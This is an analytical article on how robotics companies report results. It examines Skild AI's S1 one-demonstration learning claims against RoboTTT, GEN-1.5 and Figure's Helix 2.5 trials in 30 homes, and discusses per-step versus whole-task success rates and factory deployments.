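The day after the announcement, van Weelie (2026) wrote in *Skild AI launches S1* that S1 reached 66% success on tasks it had never seen. This figure is the share of a task's individual steps that succeeded, not the share of tasks the robot finished. When the robot failed a step, a person fixed the problem so that the team could grade the next one.

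Helping the robot past a failed step is a reasonable way to compare two policies. If a robot drops the spatula in step two and nobody helps, the researchers learn nothing about its skill at steps three to ten. But people helped the robot through some of the tasks, and the post does not report how often S1 finished a whole task alone.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a task has ten steps, each succeeds 66% of the time independently of the others, and the robot gets no second tries. The chance that all ten succeed is

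0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.016, or about 1.6%.

The robot would need to succeed at about 93% of steps to have a 50% chance of finishing a ten-step task, since 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. For a 30-step task, it would need nearly 98%. Even the fine-tuned policy's 86% would give only about a 22% chance of completing ten steps.

These figures are not an estimate of S1's completion rate, because S1 often tries again after a mistake and its failures may not be independent. If 66% were its success rate on first tries, one independent second try at each failed step would raise the 1.6% to about 29%. It is unclear from the post whether the 66% already counts steps that S1 got right on a later try. If all the failures fell in the same third of the runs, S1 would complete the other two-thirds without a mistake. A per-step average of 66% is therefore compatible with anything from no flawless runs to about 66% of them.

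### Other systems that learn from one demonstration

In *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) tested a policy they developed at NVIDIA, Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin on three assembly tasks. The policy earned an average of 79% of the points for partial progress. It fully completed 9 of 20 runs of one task, 13 of 20 of another, and 2 of 10 of the longest, which has ten stages and takes about five minutes.

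RoboTTT adds small networks to an existing VLA that keep learning while the robot works. At each time step t, the policy updates a small network's weights W:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇‖f(Kₜ) − Vₜ‖²

K and V are two encodings of what the robot is currently seeing and doing, f is the small network, and η sets the size of the update. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction to change the weights so that the network better predicts V from K. The network thereby stores a compressed record of the past. Its size is fixed, so a longer history does not slow the robot down. The policy trained on histories of up to 8,000 steps, or more than four minutes. This is not strictly in-context learning as Skild uses the term, because some of the weights change during the task.

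In the one-video test, a person assembled a circuit by hand and the robot had to build the same one. It succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, while a version with a different kind of memory failed all 10. The circuits were new, but Jiang and colleagues had already trained the policy on robot data from 20 other circuit layouts, paired with human videos of the same layouts. The task was therefore much less novel than making a pancake for the first time.

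The circuit test also shows why assuming that steps are independent can mislead. RoboTTT completed 60% of its runs, and its average score for partial progress was only slightly higher, at 65%. The six successful runs account for nearly all of those points, so the four failed runs earned only about an eighth of the available points on average.

Generalist AI tested its GEN-1.5 model on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Given one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, the model succeeded 59% of the time. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. The demonstrations usually included the movements themselves, recorded with handheld grippers or by the robot, so GEN-1.5 received more information than a video of human hands would provide. It could copy a person's bare hands only "in some cases." Its 59% success rate is for short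 tasks and Skild's 66% is for individual steps, so we can't tell from these rates which model is better.

Skild says in its post that RoboTTT and GEN-1.5 largely cover tasks that are short or already in the training data. That is a fair description of RoboTTT's circuits. Generalist AI, however, says it chose GEN-1.5's tasks without regard to what was in the training data and did not engineer them into the data beforehand, so it is unclear how new they were.

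The roboticist Chris Paxton argues in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics* (2026) that language leaves too much unsaid. The instruction "put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes or which way the labels should face. A demonstration shows both, and people who aren't roboticists can record one. Paxton thinks that results from Generalist AI, Skild, the startup Rhoda and Ant Group's robotics team have shown "conclusively" that this kind of learning can scale to general manipulation. He also describes a study that predates Skild's work, in which Edward Johns and colleagues taught a robot a thousand tasks in a day, with one demonstration each.

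Accounts differ on where the ability comes from. Paxton writes that it does not seem to arise naturally in robot models and often needs specific training, which is how Skild built S1. Generalist AI reports that it emerged in GEN-1.5 without any such training. If Generalist AI is right, other companies with enough data may get the same ability without copying Skild's method.

### What outsiders can check

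When S1 came out, Skild released no model weights, no paper and no way for outside programmers to use the model, as van Weelie noted. LocoFormer did come with a paper. Skild designed the S1 benchmarks and ran the tests itself, and it did not report the number of tasks or trials in its post. Mossalgue seems right to conclude, in *Skild's S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video*, that robots may need less data for each task but that reliable completion remains uncertain.

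Pathak told Wessling that the team has been answering questions on social media by showing S1 doing new tasks. Tasks that strangers suggest are a better test than tasks the company picks, though Skild still decides which results to post. Outsiders would learn more if Skild fixed a list of tasks in advance and reported the number of attempts and the share finished without help. Judging results is difficult beyond Skild too. Paxton (2026) wrote in December that it is still hard to tell what actually works in robotics.

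Observers disagree about how close robotics is to the point that language models reached with ChatGPT. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reports that robots still struggle with simple jobs such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. Gupta, Skild's other founder, told The Next Web (2026) that he saw "a start of a GPT moment" coming over the next year to year and a half.

Pathak was more cautious a week later. He compared S1 to the shift in language models from fine-tuning a model for each task to writing a prompt, but he did not think robotics was quite at its ChatGPT moment. He asked himself whether the technology was ready for people's homes and answered, "Not quite. But this is the first sign of what we believe might come."

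## Places outside the laboratory

People could use ChatGPT the day OpenAI released it because they needed only a browser. A robot needs someone to install it, fit it into the site's existing work and repair it when it breaks. In the NVIDIA AI Podcast's *One Brain, Any Robot* (2026), Pathak called deployment itself "a big technical challenge" and said it had been Skild's "first priority from day one."

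*The Hidden Pillar of Robotics*, an unsigned post by the Skild team from September 2026, gives the example of a model the team had taught to cook eggs a year earlier. The robot cooked its first egg after a week, but the team needed two more months to make it reliable with different eggs and setups. A video of the first egg would have looked much the same as one made two months later.

A factory also needs speed. Suppose a production line has ten stations and each takes a minute. If a robot takes over one station and needs ten minutes, the line slows to one product every ten minutes, even if the robot never makes a mistake.

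This argument suits Skild, which makes its money from deployments. The post ends with the claim that "the era of demos is over," though Skild released its film of a humanoid playing soccer the same month. Still, a customer's site is a harder test than a film, because the robot has to work on ordinary days, without retakes.

### Factories first, homes last

In *The Reindustrial Revolution* (2026), the Skild team writes that robots need data to improve, but only robots that already work well can go out and gather it. Skild plans to start in factories and similar places, where conditions vary least, then move to hospitals and hotels, and finally to homes.

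For an unfamiliar job, such as assembling computer hardware, Skild records a few days of data on the robot or recreates the job in simulation, then fine-tunes the general model. Data from many of these specialized robots goes back into the general model, so the next job should need less data of its own. The company calls this process a data flywheel.

Pathak does not expect home robots soon. He thinks people will first have to get used to robots in places like grocery stores and hospitals, according to TBPN Digest's *Skild AI raises $1.4B at $14B valuation* (2026), which summarizes an interview from January. He compared a home robot to a massage chair, which most owners stop using within months.

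On the podcast, one of the founders, probably Gupta, gave a more serious reason when he asked what would happen if a humanoid fell over with a child nearby. He said Skild's employees bet gelato on when home robots will arrive. Some expect them in two or three years, while others think that is too optimistic. The host asked for a robot that folds laundry and was told he could have one this year, but might not want a machine that stood in a corner and did nothing else.

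Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence gave another reason in *Sergey Levine*, an August 2026 interview with Peterman. He said early chatbots were useful despite their mistakes because people could rephrase a question until they got a good answer, but a robot that needs this much attention saves its owner little work.

1X is selling early access to NEO, its humanoid robot for the home, for $20,000, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise it through unfamiliar or complicated tasks.

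### Three checks before a robot starts work

In the podcast, Gupta described how Skild tests a robot before deployment, using the example of fitting a busbar, a metal bar that distributes electrical power, to a rack of computer servers. The transcript does not label the speakers, but this speaker referred to "what Deepak was talking about," so he was not Pathak.

Skild first checks whether the robot fits the busbar properly and quickly enough, since a robot that took a day over each one would be useless. Gupta said measures like these account for 90% or 95% of what matters.

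Next, the team changes the conditions. Someone might leave a box in the way or turn the lights off completely. Skild draws up a list of such changes before each deployment, and the robot has to stay safe through all of them, ideally while continuing to work.

The last check is whether the robot stays safe when something breaks. If someone cuts the camera's cable, the robot can no longer see, and separate software limits, which Skild calls guardrails, must stop it or at least keep it inside its permitted area.

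Only the second check tests generalization, and it covers only the changes that Skild's engineers thought of. If they also train the robot on those changes, it no longer faces new conditions. A robot can pass the third check by stopping, which is the right thing to do but doesn't show how well it copes. Gupta described the checks without giving pass marks or results.

### Where Skild's robots work

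In its September post, Skild reported more than 60 paying customers and an annual revenue run rate of $100 million, ten months after its first commercial deployment. A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so Skild had not necessarily earned $100 million. The customers use its robots for deliveries, security, site inspection, food preparation and work in warehouses, factories and data centers. Skild attributes 10% of its revenue to "mobility" and 4% to "Fetch solutions," but does not break down the other 86%.

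The number of robots is less clear. Tutova, who interviewed Gupta, wrote in August that Skild's software ran hundreds of factory machines. She also put its revenue at about $30 million in under six months of 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with the September post, which implies that the first commercial deployment took place around November 2025. Either Skild earned the money very quickly or customers were paying before that deployment.

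Skild has named a few of the companies it works with:

| Partner | Work | Status in Skild's posts | Training for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn and NVIDIA | Assembling servers | "Will ship" in March 2026, "are deploying" in September | A "small amount" of robot data |
| Sumitomo Wiring Systems | Making wire harnesses | "Working towards" deployment | Not stated |
| Mitsui & Co. | Commercial kitchens | Pilot | Not stated |
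| ABB Robotics and Universal Robots | Adding Skild's model to their robots | Partnerships announced in March | A "small amount" of data for each new task |

The Foxconn line in Houston is the best documented. Two robot arms place a busbar and a limit block, drive 16 screws and then remove the block. In March, people were still doing this job. Skild released a video in which the robot adjusts its drill when something disturbs the setup, and said that the fine-tuning data did not necessarily come from a real robot. The companies call this an "early commercial deployment" in Reuters' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* (2026).

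By September, NVIDIA was describing the work as "already in action on the factory floor." NVIDIA's account is not independent, because it invests in Skild and supplies it, and the line builds NVIDIA's own products. NVIDIA also referred to "more than 60 deployment partnerships," while Skild had referred to paying customers. In their posts, neither company says how many robots are on the line, how many hours they have worked or how often they fail.

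According to Salvador, BMW has been more specific about a humanoid from Figure AI. During a ten-month pilot at a South Carolina plant in 2025, the robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. BMW also disclosed that it had added safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage to accommodate the robot.

Skild's revenue is also weak evidence for S1, its newest model. S1 had been out for only two weeks when Skild announced the $100 million figure, so earlier models must have earned nearly all of it. About a week later, Crow (2026) reported in *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* that Skild had tested S1 at the Houston factory and planned to deploy it in the real world by 2027. Skild told Crow that S1 cuts training time to hours. If so, S1 would need far less preparation than the few days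 of data collection the founders described in April, but customers have not yet confirmed this.

### What a million welds teach

Levine told Peterman that "generalization is sort of a property of many trials, not of one trial." A robot doing a dull chore with a new object in a new place may show more generalization than a robot doing a backflip it has practiced millions of times.

A deployed robot supplies many trials, but if it works at one station, most of them are nearly identical. A robot fine-tuned to fit one busbar could do so perfectly for a year and still fail with a different rack. Physical Intelligence wrote in 2025 that methods with only weak generalization can be very successful in a building where the objects and their locations never change. According to Salvador, five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025. Most presumably needed little or no generalization.

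Levine applied the same reasoning to training data. He imagined a car factory where a robotic arm makes a million welds a month. A company that trained on those welds would be unlikely to get anything more capable than the welding robot it already has.

Skild partly accepts this. In its September post, the team says that thousands more recordings of a robot opening the same bottle cap may add little to that robot's skill, but argues that the recordings become valuable when combined with data from many other jobs. Gupta had made a related argument in the podcast, that a rare case in one industry is common in another. For example, a package dropped in a robot's path might be unusual on an assembly line but routine in a warehouse. A model trained on data from both would be ready for it on the assembly line.

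Levine agrees that variety helps. He told Peterman that even a company building a warehouse robot would do better to train it on many kinds of tasks, including putting away silverware. The walking experiments described earlier are also evidence that variety helps.

Levine is less sure that factories are the best place to find that variety. He said they are easier and safer to start in, but a model learns less from each hour of data collected there. It would learn more in homes, but a robot has to be much better before anyone can put it in one. He also described how engineers in the 1990s tried to make self-driving easier by putting magnetic sensors along highways. The sensors could not deal with a pedestrian or a piece of trash in the road, and the approach failed. Waymo made progress by driving in San Francisco, where it had to face those problems.

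Experience from factories may prepare a robot for hospitals only if the factories are messy enough, which is a reasonable objection to Pathak's order of factories before hospitals. Pathak has said that Skild concentrates on sites where robots work alongside people, which would help because people are unpredictable. But rare cases may be specific to one industry. For example, a screw that goes in crooked on a server rack has no obvious equivalent in a kitchen.

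Skild may not be able to use all of its customers' data either. NVIDIA says experience from deployments can inform the general model only "where customer agreements permit." Manufacturers with secret processes have good reason to refuse permission.

If the flywheel works, each deployment improves the general model, and Skild should need less new data with each new customer for jobs of similar difficulty. Skild has more than 60 customers, so it probably has enough records to plot this and check. Its posts so far describe the new data only in phrases like "a small amount," which are too vague to show whether the flywheel is working.

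### Figure's test in 30 homes

In September 2026, Figure AI rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoids do three chores in them, using a new model called Helix 2.5. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced the test with four hours of video and called work in unseen places the "holy grail for robotics."

Figure first trained the model on Index, its dataset of recorded human behavior, then fine-tuned a separate version for each chore using data from other places. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026) sets out the rules. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and did not adjust the models between homes. The robots used each home's own beds and sofas. Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding, and checked that none of them had appeared in the data for the chores. People scattered the toys and crumpled the towels without a fixed layout.

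The robot had to finish the chore within a time limit, such as one minute per toy or three minutes per towel. It got no credit for finishing part of it, and the attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. To measure what Index contributed, Figure ran the same trials with models that had only the chore-specific training.

| Chore | Requirement | With Index | Without Index |
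|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

This is a much stricter measure than Skild's 66% for S1, which counted individual steps. If success with each toy were independent of the others, a robot would need to succeed with about 94% of toys to clear a room of 14 toys 40% of the time, since 0.94¹⁴ ≈ 0.4. The equivalent figure for towels is about 89%. Figure's 56% may therefore reflect better performance than Skild's 66%, although the two companies tested very different tasks and Figure had fine-tuned its models for these three.

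The homes and objects were new to the robots, but the chores were not. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that each tested task made up at most 1.9% of the Index dataset, but that small share could still be many hours of recordings. Figure says Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, so 1% of one day's recordings would be 500 hours.

The homes may not have been very varied either. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) described them as still looking like 30 well-lit show homes, but called the result impressive progress. The robots succeeded at least once in every home.

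Two competitors were less impressed. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robots failed nearly half the time and said useful work requires both generalization and reliability. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, argued that the results proved Figure's method cannot generalize, because a system that generalizes would work every time in a new place.

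Ensslen's definition combines generalization with reliability. A robot that finishes 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes might also finish only 56% in the home where it trained, in which case it would be generalizing very well but unreliable everywhere. To tell the two apart, Figure would need to report how the same models did in familiar homes. The closest comparison is with its previous model, Helix 02, which had trained on data from the place where it worked. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 matched that model's success rate at a single site, with half as much data for the chores. This suggests that the unfamiliar homes were not the main cause of the failures, though the comparison is between two different models.

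Figure expects more data to raise the success rate. It trained models on four amounts of data, each double the previous one, and the models' errors in predicting the robot's next movement fell steadily as the data increased. The results from the three smaller amounts predicted the fourth result almost exactly. But a customer cannot work out from a smaller prediction error how many more beds the robot will make.

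Figure designed, ran and scored this test, so it is no more independent than Skild's tests of S1. But it is better evidence about unfamiliar places, because Figure published the number of attempts and counted the failures.
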